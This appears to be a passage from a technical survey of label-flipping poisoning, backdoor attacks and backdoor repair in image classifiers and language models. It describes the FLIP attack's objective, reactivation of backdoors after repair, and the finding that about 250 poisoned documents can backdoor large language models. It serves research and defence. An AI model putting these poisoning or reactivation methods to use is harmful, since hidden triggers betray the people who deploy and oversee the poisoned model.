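
At an equilibrium of this game, the attack flips labels in response to the model's dual variables, and training on the flipped labels leaves those variables unchanged. Bal and colleagues prove that if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, the dual variables stay close and converge to it.

The theorem doesn't establish how accurate the resulting classifier is or how many false labels it can withstand. It also doesn't establish where training ends up from a distant starting point, and in the experiments all the dual variables started at zero. A second result covers any starting point, but only if the gap between the k-th largest dual variable and the next largest is large compared with the effect of the flips.

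The proof requires the attack to flip the same labels in every round near the equilibrium, so it assumes that no dual variables are tied. But in a trained SVM, every point on the wrong side of the boundary has a dual variable equal to the maximum, C, so a dataset with many false labels is likely to produce many ties. The proof also assumes that the attack flips the top k labels, while the algorithm chooses k at random from the top B and keeps changing which labels it flips.

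The argument about step size also has a gap. The proof requires a constant to be below 1, and according to the paper, a small enough step ensures this. For the kernel in the experiments, however, the constant is below 1 only if each point's similarities to all the other points add up to less than 1, which is implausible for 500 points close together in a plane. The gap is easy to repair because, while the labels stay fixed, each round is ordinary projected gradient descent on a convex problem, which converges in Euclidean distance.

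### The Moon data

Bal and colleagues report "robust accuracy", meaning accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on poisoned labels. This differs from the adversarial accuracy in earlier sections because the test inputs are not perturbed.

Their first dataset, Moon, is artificial. Its points form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class. They trained on 500 points and averaged the results over five splits of the data. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

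| False labels | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Network, ordinary training | Network, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

With 25% false labels, FLORAL's accuracy was five points higher than the plain SVM's and 11 points higher than the PGD-trained network's. FLORAL lost almost no accuracy on clean data. PGD training raised the network's accuracy considerably with 15% and 20% false labels, but by less than a point with 25%. At 25%, the PGD-trained network's accuracy peaked at 74.0% and fell to 65.5% by the end of training. The PGD budget of 8/255 was tiny for data whose coordinates range from −2.5 to 2.5, so a larger budget might have given a different result.

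Bal and colleagues poisoned the data by flipping the labels of the points farthest from a linear classifier's boundary. These points are much like the ones they describe as easy to distinguish when they object to the plain min-max problem. FLORAL's advantage on this data therefore doesn't confirm their argument that support vectors are the most damaging targets.

They also tried several values of k for FLORAL and reported the best one. They helped the competing defences too, by setting them according to the true share of false labels, which a real defender would not know. With a poorly chosen kernel (C = 100 and γ = 10), a clustering filter called Curie was more accurate than FLORAL at 25% poison (74.4% compared with 72.0%).

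### IMDB: how much of the gain comes from FLORAL?

The second dataset contains 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, each labelled positive or negative. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 20,000 of them. They took an embedding of each review, a list of 768 numbers, from the model's last layer and trained FLORAL and the other SVMs on these embeddings. The attack flipped the labels of the reviews that a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean data identified as most influential.

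| False labels | RoBERTa | Plain SVM on embeddings | FLORAL on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.10% | 91.13% | 91.13% |
| 25% | 86.12% | 88.86% | 88.96% |
| 35% | 80.53% | 86.60% | 87.13% |
| 40% | 77.17% | 85.84% | 86.36% |

With 40% of the labels poisoned, FLORAL scored 9.2 points higher than RoBERTa, but 8.7 of those came with the change to a plain SVM on the embeddings. Flipping labels during training added half a point. K-LID, an SVM method that gives suspicious examples less weight, reached 85.94%.

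Even the gain from changing the classifier may be misleading. The paper's appendix describes how Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and extracted the embeddings, but it doesn't explicitly say whether the fine-tuning labels were clean. It seems that a single model, trained on the original labels, supplied the embeddings for every level of poisoning. If so, the SVMs had features that a defender with poisoned data could not obtain, while the RoBERTa classifier they were compared with had to learn everything from the poisoned labels.

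Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show how much this can matter. They looked for false labels in CIFAR-10 by checking whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. With features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, the check ranked a random false label as more suspicious than a random true one only 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. With features from the same network trained on clean labels, the figure was 99.5%.

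### The attack budget and the restored labels

The best label-flip budget B depends on how many of the training labels are false. On the Moon dataset, a small budget worked best when all labels were correct, because every extra flip trained the model on a false label. Larger budgets worked better on heavily poisoned data. A defender who doesn't know the share of false labels therefore has to guess the budget, much as with the perturbation budget in PGD training.

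FLORAL also undid some of the original poisoning. With only two classes, flipping a false label makes it true, and mislabelled points often have large dual variables because they disagree with their neighbours. On the poisoned Moon sets, FLORAL restored 25–35% of the false labels on average, which would be 31 to 44 labels if 125 of 500 points were mislabelled. This excludes the true labels that the training attack made false.

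### Attacks that FLORAL did not use in training

Bal and colleagues then tested three published attacks. Alfa and alfa-tilt choose flips that increase the difference in error between a model trained on the altered labels and one trained on the originals. The third, LFA, comes from *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018). LFA tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the model each time and keeps the flip that causes the largest loss on a separate validation set. It then repeats the search to find the next flip.

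The table shows accuracy at the end of training with 25% of the labels false. "MNIST 1/7" is the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. The top-k attack is the one FLORAL uses in training.

| Data and attack | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Label sanitisation | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, alfa | 76.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | 82.4% | 72.2% | 79.1% | 72.0% |
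| Moon, LFA | 90.3% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 75.3% |
| MNIST 1/7, alfa-tilt | 78.8% | 71.3% | 52.6% | 75.4% |
| MNIST 1/7, top-k | 83.0% | 74.1% | 79.5% | 75.0% |

FLORAL did better than the plain SVM in every row, so it also helps against attacks it doesn't train on. With less poisoned data, it did not always do better. Against LFA with 5% false labels, FLORAL reached 95.4% and the plain SVM 96.7%.

None of these attackers took FLORAL into account. An adaptive attacker could train the same defence and look for label flips that survive it, as in the tests by Geiping and colleagues. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that protection may vary with the attack. They describe a version for more than two classes but tested only two-class tasks. They also measured only overall accuracy, and an attacker might change the answer for one chosen input without noticeably lowering it.

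### Correcting suspicious labels

Label sanitisation, the defence in the fourth column, also comes from Paudice and colleagues. It finds each training point's nearest neighbours and gives the point their most common label if the share of neighbours with that label meets a set threshold. If 7 of 10 neighbours are labelled "spam", an email labelled "not spam" is relabelled "spam" at a threshold of 50% but keeps its label at 80%.

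Paudice and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on three datasets, using 100 training examples from each. When LFA flipped 20% of the labels, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on MNIST 1/7 and 4.5 on spam. With sanitisation, the error was close to its clean-data level on two datasets and slightly higher on MNIST. Without an attack, the defence reduced accuracy slightly. It also needed a small trusted validation set to choose the number of neighbours.

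Sanitisation was less reliable in Bal and colleagues' tests. On clean Moon data, its accuracy was 88.1%, against 96.8% for the plain SVM, although the gap disappeared with two other kernel settings. On IMDB with 40% false labels, its accuracy fell to 70.6%, the lowest of any method. With so many false labels, most of a point's neighbours may be mislabelled too, and the method then spreads the errors.

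### A guarantee for each prediction

Users of FLORAL or sanitisation can't tell whether a particular prediction depends on a few false labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) developed a defence that makes this possible. Each training label is flipped at random with probability q before a classifier is trained, and the defence predicts the label that the test example would receive most often over all possible random flips. If the majority is large enough, an attacker who changes only a few labels can't overturn it.

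For two classes, if the winning answer has a share p of the vote, it is safe against any r flips with

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q / (1 − q)))

Suppose p is 0.99. With q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.92, so the formula can't guarantee safety against even one flip. With q = 0.4, it is 19.9, which guarantees safety against up to 19 flips. But more noise makes a 99% majority harder to reach, so choosing q involves a trade-off.

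Training a classifier for every possible set of flips would be impossible. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier on fixed features, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. This lets them calculate a bound on the vote directly, with about as much computation as ordinary classification.

On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker could change an undefended model's answer for more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels per image. With smoothing, 81.3% of test images had a correct answer that no set of 23 flips could change. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were guaranteed a correct answer against up to 175 flips, which is 0.35% of the training labels.

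These guarantees cover far fewer false labels than the 25% or 40% in the FLORAL experiments, but they hold against every possible choice of flips, including adaptive ones. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on MNIST 1/7, where the smoothed classifier had 94.5% accuracy without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

Bal and colleagues also compared FLORAL with this smoothing method. With 25% false labels on MNIST 1/7, FLORAL reached 83.0% accuracy and smoothing at most 70.6%. On Moon, smoothing scored only 55.7% even with clean labels, little better than guessing, so that comparison mainly shows that a linear classifier didn't suit the data.

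### Backdoors planted through labels alone

FLORAL deals with label poisoning that has no trigger, but an attacker who controls only the labels can also plant a backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes an earlier attack by Chen and colleagues (2022) on models that list several objects in each picture. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a person, a bicycle and a traffic light. The attacker changes the labels of training pictures that already contain the combination. When the combination appears in later pictures, the model can miss an object, report one that isn't there or confuse one with another.

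Jha and colleagues' own attack, FLIP, works with ordinary single-label classifiers and a trigger that never appears in the training images. The attacker first trains an "expert" network on conventionally poisoned data, with the trigger added to images of one class and false labels attached, and saves its parameters along the way. The attacker then looks for labels that make training on clean images imitate the expert's training. From the same saved parameters θₖ, one training step on the expert's data leads to θₖ₊₁ and one on clean images with the new labels leads to φₖ₊₁. FLIP adjusts the labels to reduce

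‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

Gradient matching similarly imitates the effect of a mislabelled image, but it changes pixels instead of labels. FLIP's labels can at first be mixtures, such as 60% "truck" and 40% "deer". In the last step, the attacker flips only the labels of the images whose mixtures most strongly favour a wrong class.

With 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the backdoor worked 99.4% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. A variant called softFLIP, which keeps the mixed labels, can plant a backdoor when a network learns from another model's predictions. This process had seemed safe. In an ordinary test of it, a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time in the first model worked only 0.2% of the time in the second.

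Bal and colleagues did not test FLORAL against either attack. The method might offer little protection against FLIP if it used embeddings from a network trained on the flipped labels, because those embeddings could already respond to the trigger.

Dey and Islam tried to remove FLIP's false labels before training. They computed each image's features with DINOv2, a public image model trained without the CIFAR-10 labels, and compared them with the average features of every class. They deleted images whose features matched another class clearly better than their own and trained a new network on the rest. The table compares this audit with SPECTRE, which filters data using the features of a network trained on the poisoned data. In each case the attacker flipped 3% of the labels.

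| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Label audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Label audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

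The audit deleted far fewer images and raised clean accuracy in both cases, but it only weakened the backdoor that made the network classify dogs as cats. Some dogs look enough like cats for a false label to seem plausible. A network trained on clean labels also mistook 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger for cats, so the attack doesn't account for all of the remaining 24.30%.

An attacker who knew about the audit could avoid it by flipping only labels that it would not flag. In the dog-to-cat case, the audit then caught 1.4% of the flips, while a simpler check of each image's nearest neighbours caught 58.5%. However, switching to the simpler check did not clearly make the network safer. Avoiding the audit had already weakened the backdoor, and deleting suspicious images lowered its success rate by only another four or five percentage points, to between 14% and 24%.

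## Removing a backdoor from a trained model with adversarial examples

Auditing labels requires the training set. Someone who downloads a trained model, or pays another company to train one, may never see that data. If the model has a backdoor, the defender has to repair it, usually with a few hundred or a few thousand trusted images, which are too few to train a good network from scratch. Several repair methods begin by running an adversarial attack on the infected model.

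### Adversarial examples that land on the target label

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted adversarial attacks, which try to cause any misclassification, on networks that already had a backdoor. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the classes. On a backdoored network, more than 40% of the adversarial examples received the backdoor's target label, although none of the images contained the trigger. The pattern held for each of the ten possible target labels and for patch, overlay and warp triggers.

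The internal features of these adversarial examples also resembled those of triggered images. Niu and colleagues suggest that planting a backdoor leaves the network with neurons that respond to the trigger, and that a gradient-based attack activates the same neurons because that is an easy way to cause an error.

A defender can weaken the backdoor by perturbing trusted images to fool the infected model, then training the model on them with their true labels. This is much like training it on correctly labeled images of dogs, ships and trucks that contain the trigger, so the trigger stops predicting the target class. In the simplest version, the defender then trains the model on clean images to recover lost accuracy.

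PGD training made Weng and colleagues' stickers more effective as triggers, but their training set included images with the stickers, and the stickers predicted the label. A trusted dataset contains no such images, so training on it does not reward the network for responding to the trigger.

Niu and colleagues also prove a result for a linear model with K classes, in which the attacker adds a pattern P to ℓ training images. Of the adversarial perturbation's total length, the share that points along P is at least

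aA / √(a²A² + (A + c)²)

where a = √2 − 1, A = ℓ|P|² and c = √2K / (e^τ + K). A grows with the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger, and c shrinks as the margin τ between the classes widens. However large A becomes, the bound never exceeds 0.38. A random direction in a CIFAR-10 image would typically have an overlap of only about 0.02, so the perturbation leans strongly towards the trigger. But Niu and colleagues call the two "very similar", which is more than the theorem guarantees.

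### I-BAU: one perturbation for all images

PGD makes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas a typical trigger works on nearly all of them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore look for a single perturbation δ that raises the average loss over all n clean images:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

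In ordinary adversarial training, the maximum over δ is inside the average over images, so each image has its own δ. The attack raises the loss on the true labels because the defender doesn't know the backdoor's target class and so can't aim at it.

Sharing one perturbation across images allows a much larger budget, because the perturbation can't be tailored to each image. Zeng and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 10, which would make ordinary adversarial training fail, and found that a large budget had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy. A 3-by-3 patch that turns black pixels white fits within this budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the patch changes 27 values by 1 each, so its ℓ2 norm is √27, or about 5.2.

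The obvious algorithm alternates between finding δ and training against it. In 20 runs this gave erratic results, partly because the search for δ rarely reaches the true maximum. I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, corrects for this:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Hold the model's parameters fixed and take a few gradient steps that raise the average loss H, keeping δ within the budget.
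3. Estimate how δ would change if the parameters changed slightly.
4. Add this effect to the gradient and adjust the parameters to lower the loss.
5. Return to the first step with the new parameters.

The corrected gradient, which Zeng and colleagues call the implicit hypergradient, is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

Ordinary adversarial training uses only ∂H/∂θ, the derivative of the loss H with respect to the model's parameters θ, which can be wrong if the search for the worst perturbation δ stops early. Suppose H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 5. The worst perturbation is δ = 5, where the correct gradient is also 5. If the search stops at δ = 4, ∂H/∂θ is only 4. At that point, H still rises with δ at a rate of 5 − 4 = 1, and the worst δ rises by 1 for each unit increase in θ. Adding the product of these two rates, 1 × 1, corrects the gradient to 5. For a neural network, this correction is only approximate.

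Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave the defender 5,000 clean ones. I-BAU reduced the attack's success rate from 98.28% to 12.30% when the trigger was a white square, and from 99.78% to 12.96% when it was a Hello Kitty overlay. Zeng and colleagues consider a rate near 10%, the level of random guessing, a good result. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 points for the square and 2.5 for the overlay.

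The method also worked with very little data, but it reduced accuracy more. Against a watermark trigger, repairing the model with 2,500 clean images lowered its clean accuracy from 84.92% to 82.21% and left an attack success rate of 6.96%. With only 100 images, clean accuracy fell to 76.9% and the attack success rate was 4.00%. Neural Cleanse left the backdoor almost intact with so few images.

### Shared adversarial unlearning: mistakes that two models have in common

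Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU assumes one trigger for all images, while newer attacks such as IAB vary the trigger from image to image. They return to separate perturbations for each image but train only against those that could matter for the backdoor.

Suppose a triggered dog fools the infected model into answering "aeroplane", the target class. If the backdoor survives the repair, the repaired model also answers "aeroplane". A perturbed dog that fools only one of the models, or that one calls a cat and the other a ship, can't be such a case. Wei and colleagues therefore minimise

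R_cl(θ) + λR_share(θ)

where R_cl is the error on clean images. R_share is the share of images for which some allowed perturbation makes both models give the same wrong answer.

The repaired model starts as a copy of the infected one, which stays fixed. For each clean image, five PGD steps look for a perturbation of up to 0.2 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that raises the loss of both models and brings their outputs closer together. The repaired model then learns from the clean image as usual. If the infected model misclassifies the perturbed image, the repaired model also receives a penalty of

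−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability it gives to the infected model's wrong answer. If it is 90% sure that the perturbed dog is an aeroplane, the penalty is 2.3. At 10%, the penalty is only 0.1, even if the model still doesn't recognise a dog. This is a weaker demand than ordinary adversarial training makes.

Wei and colleagues tested each half of the method on Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the training data poisoned. Before any repair, the overlay attack had a success rate of 99.71%, and the model's clean accuracy was 56.03%.

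| Perturbations | Training on perturbed images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | With true labels | 46.39% | 38.03% |
| Ordinary | With the penalty | 53.16% | 69.22% |
| Shared | With true labels | 38.35% | 1.77% |
| Shared | With the penalty | 51.47% | 1.02% |

The search for shared mistakes removed the backdoor, and the penalty preserved most of the clean accuracy.

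### Adversarial neuron pruning: perturbing the weights

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturb the network instead of the images. Their attack multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δₖ and its bias by 1 + ξₖ, choosing δₖ and ξₖ between −ε and ε to raise the loss on clean images. Under this attack, backdoored networks misclassified more images than a clean network did, mostly as the target label. Neurons that serve the backdoor are barely active on clean images, but slightly larger weights and biases can activate them without the trigger.

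The defence gives each neuron a mask mₖ between 0 and 1, which scales its weights w, and looks for masks that minimise

αL(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The part weighted by α protects clean accuracy. The other part favours low masks for neurons that a small perturbation can turn against the network. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set every mask to 1.
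2. Draw a batch of clean images and a random perturbation of the neurons.
3. Take one gradient-sign step of size ε that raises the loss, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Adjust the masks to lower the objective.
5. After 2,000 rounds, remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred images are enough to fit the masks. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99.97% to 0.45% for a patch trigger and from 100% to 0.46% for an overlay trigger. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points for the patch and 1.4 points for the overlay.

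The strength of the inner attack matters in an unusual way. The table gives the overlay's success rate after pruning.

| Attack steps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 13.40% | 1.30% |
| 5 | 1.06% | 5.30% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 31.34% |

A one-step attack was too weak to expose the backdoor neurons with the small budget. With the large budget, more steps made the defence worse, because the attack could also do harm through many healthy neurons. The method removed 296 neurons after ten steps and 233 after one, yet more of the backdoor survived after ten.

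### The three methods on one benchmark

Wei and colleagues compared all three methods on BackdoorBench, a public test suite, using CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. The defender had 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training set. The suite's patch is a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner, and its overlay is a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*). Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

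| Trigger | No defence | Neuron pruning | I-BAU | Shared unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 91.3% / 95.0% | 90.9% / 4.9% | 89.2% / 1.2% | 89.3% / 1.5% |
| Overlay (Blended) | 93.5% / 99.9% | 93.0% / 84.9% | 88.7% / 14.0% | 91.0% / 6.1% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 84.5% / 98.3% | 83.4% / 36.4% | 85.9% / 1.3% | 88.6% / 1.7% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 91.3% / 89.7% | 91.3% / 2.2% | 90.9% / 3.4% | 91.3% / 1.0% |
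| Varies by image (IAB) | 90.7% / 98.3% | 91.0% / 1.3% | 90.3% / 63.4% | 91.6% / 1.3% |
| Average of seven attacks | 91.0% / 96.9% | 90.7% / 32.8% | 88.9% / 15.3% | 90.4% / 2.5% |

All three methods stopped the patch attack, whereas PGD training from scratch failed to stop it in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests. I-BAU failed against IAB, as one would expect from Wei and colleagues' objection.

Neuron pruning did far worse against the overlay than in Wu and Wang's own test. Their overlay was a random pattern instead of a cartoon. They also used a fixed cut-off for the masks, whereas in BackdoorBench the amount of pruning depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. Either difference might explain the gap. Wu and colleagues also note that pruning doesn't suit networks without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values.

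A trigger can still cause harm when the attack success rate is low. After shared unlearning, the network gave the true label to only 64.9% of the images with the overlay, compared with 53.2% after I-BAU. The overlay still caused many errors, but the network rarely chose the label the attacker wanted. Some of the errors may have occurred because the cartoon obscured the picture.

Results were worse on Tiny ImageNet. I-BAU left an average attack success rate of 84.2%, and neuron pruning reduced clean accuracy from 56.3% to 41.3%. Shared unlearning stopped five of six attacks but left WaNet with a success rate of 85.8%. Wei and colleagues point out that on this dataset WaNet changes some pixel values by 0.348 on average, well beyond the training budget of 0.2. That can't fully explain the failure, since a white square can change pixel values by even more, and the success rate of that attack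 fell to 0.5%.

On CIFAR-10, repairing a trained model seems to lose less accuracy than adversarial training from scratch. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, filtering followed by PGD training averaged about 7.5 points lower clean accuracy than shared unlearning did in its own tests, with a similar attack success rate. The two sets of tests had five attacks in common and mostly used the same poisoning rate. However, Zhao and Wressnegger's method needs no trusted images and also protects against adversarial examples.

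### Five poisoned images bring the backdoor back

A repaired model may retain what it learned about the trigger even though it no longer responds to it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by retraining repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five epochs on 1,000 images. Only a few were poisoned: five for the patch, one for the overlay, ten for SSBA (the invisible pattern that varies by image) and two for the label-consistent attack.

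The experiment included two controls. One was an unpoisoned network. The other, "exact purification", repaired the infected network using the real trigger on correctly labelled images, which a defender normally can't do. The table shows attack success rates before and after retraining. The original poisoning rate was 5%.

| Network | Patch | Overlay | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
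| Never poisoned | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Neuron pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |

Both repairs had looked successful but nearly or completely failed after retraining. Three other repair methods did no better overall. Exact purification succeeded, so a lasting repair is possible, but it may require training examples that closely match the trigger. Adversarial examples that only shift towards it, as in Niu and colleagues' theorem, seem to leave part of the backdoor in place.

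An attacker who can retrain a model could also plant a new backdoor, and the controls only partly answer this objection. The same retraining hardly affected a clean network, so the repaired networks must have kept something of the old backdoor. But Min and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images carefully, because using ten patched images instead of five would have considerably raised the attack success rate of a clean network too. Infecting a repaired network with the patch may therefore take only a few poisoned images fewer than infecting a clean one. The danger is greatest for someone who repairs a model and then fine-tunes it on new data from an untrusted source.

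Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor without changing the repaired model. They trained a small generator to add a perturbation of up to 16/255 to each triggered image, so that the repaired model responded as its retrained copy would. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average, while the perturbations had little effect on images without the trigger or on clean models. The attacker needs a retrained copy of the repaired model to train the generator. Perturbations built for one repair method succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against models repaired with other methods.

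*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports that backdoors stay dormant in defended models and that altered inputs can reactivate them. Its attack is less effective when the defender adds noise to every input.

### Moving further from the infected model

To find out why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of each repaired network with those of the infected one. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate passed 20% once the infected network supplied somewhat more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed low until the infected network supplied more than 80%. Ordinary repairs seem to stop as soon as the backdoor no longer works, at a point where a little retraining can restore it.

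Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), perturbs the weights during repair, as neuron pruning does, but always towards the infected model. If W₀ stands for the infected model's parameters and W for the current ones, PAM calculates the gradient at

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

and uses it to update W. At that point the backdoor is more active, so the gradient continues to push against it after the repaired model itself has stopped responding. A larger ρ gives a more lasting repair but lowers clean accuracy. The training images carry a reconstructed trigger along with their true labels.

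Across the four attacks in the table, PAM reduced the average success rate from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% during the repair. The effect of training on the reconstructed triggers without the step towards W₀ did not last, and the patch's success rate rose from 1.1% back to 100%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested several repairs against re-activation and found that shared unlearning and neuron pruning gave only superficial safety. PAM held up better but was unreliable against some triggers, including the sinusoidal stripes. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, revises adversarial unlearning. In one re-activation test, the attack success rate after BI-BAU averaged 12.48%, close to the 10.04% for an idealised repair used as the reference. BI-BAU was also the only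 method that remained effective when the attacker had adapted the backdoor.

The problem also occurs in models that process both images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) fine-tuned repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. After repair by pruning, 50 samples were enough to bring back a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after repair by the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes from the weights the directions that the backdoor uses. But the comparison doesn't include a model that had never been poisoned, and 50 samples might be enough to plant a new backdoor in one. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor survived repair than the tests by Min and colleagues.

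### Finding the real trigger in the training data

A defender who does have the training set can search it for real triggered images, which made exact purification work. Zhao and Wressnegger's filter relied on these images' resistance to adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this resistance by counting how many PGD steps it takes to change an infected network's prediction.

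On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned, Yin and colleagues' method flagged an average of 98.35% of the poisoned images and 1.35% of the clean ones over five attacks. That would leave about 80 of 5,000 poisoned images undetected. When PGD changed the network's prediction for a poisoned image, the new prediction was the image's true class at least 40% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore relabel the flagged images with these predictions and retrain the network. After retraining, the average success rate over six attacks was 0.33%, and clean accuracy was about 85%, less than two points lower than without a defence. With 1% of the images poisoned, the method worked less well because the backdoor was weaker and the poisoned images were harder to tell from clean ones.

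*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses the greater robustness of poisoned images to find them, without any trusted data. The method trains the network to forget some images that are probably clean, so that it misclassifies other clean images too but still recognises the poisoned ones. It then trains a new model on the images identified as clean and fine-tunes it on the poisoned images with corrected labels. The paper reports an average attack success rate of almost zero across eight attacks, three of them adaptive.

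## Backdoored language models: adversarial prompts and perturbed activations

The repair methods for image classifiers follow a gradient to find harmful changes to pixels or weights. This doesn't work directly on text, because a language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel value of 100 can become 101, but no token lies a small step away from "cat" in the direction of the gradient.

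### What changes with text

A defender who wants to find a trigger in text has to search through combinations of tokens. Llama 2, the model in several of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. One trigger in those experiments is 12 tokens long, and there are about 10⁵⁴ possible phrases of that length. The trigger can also appear anywhere in the prompt, and some backdoors respond to a condition, such as the year the prompt mentions, instead of a fixed phrase.

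The harmful output is also harder to specify. A defender of a CIFAR-10 classifier can check all ten possible target labels. In a language model, the harmful output is a behaviour, such as answering a dangerous request or writing insecure code, and nobody can list all the behaviours an attacker might choose. Measuring the attack success rate also requires judging each answer. Researchers do this with keyword searches, a second language model or a program that scans code for flaws, and these methods can disagree about the same answer.

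### How many poisoned documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data, which is the measure researchers used to report. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

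The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The effect was measured by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that would be equally plausible at each point in a text. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably damaged text, and by the end of training the increase was above 200 in all the successful attacks.

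The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. To poison 0.1% of that data, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

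But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the pretraining experiments ended before the stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued.

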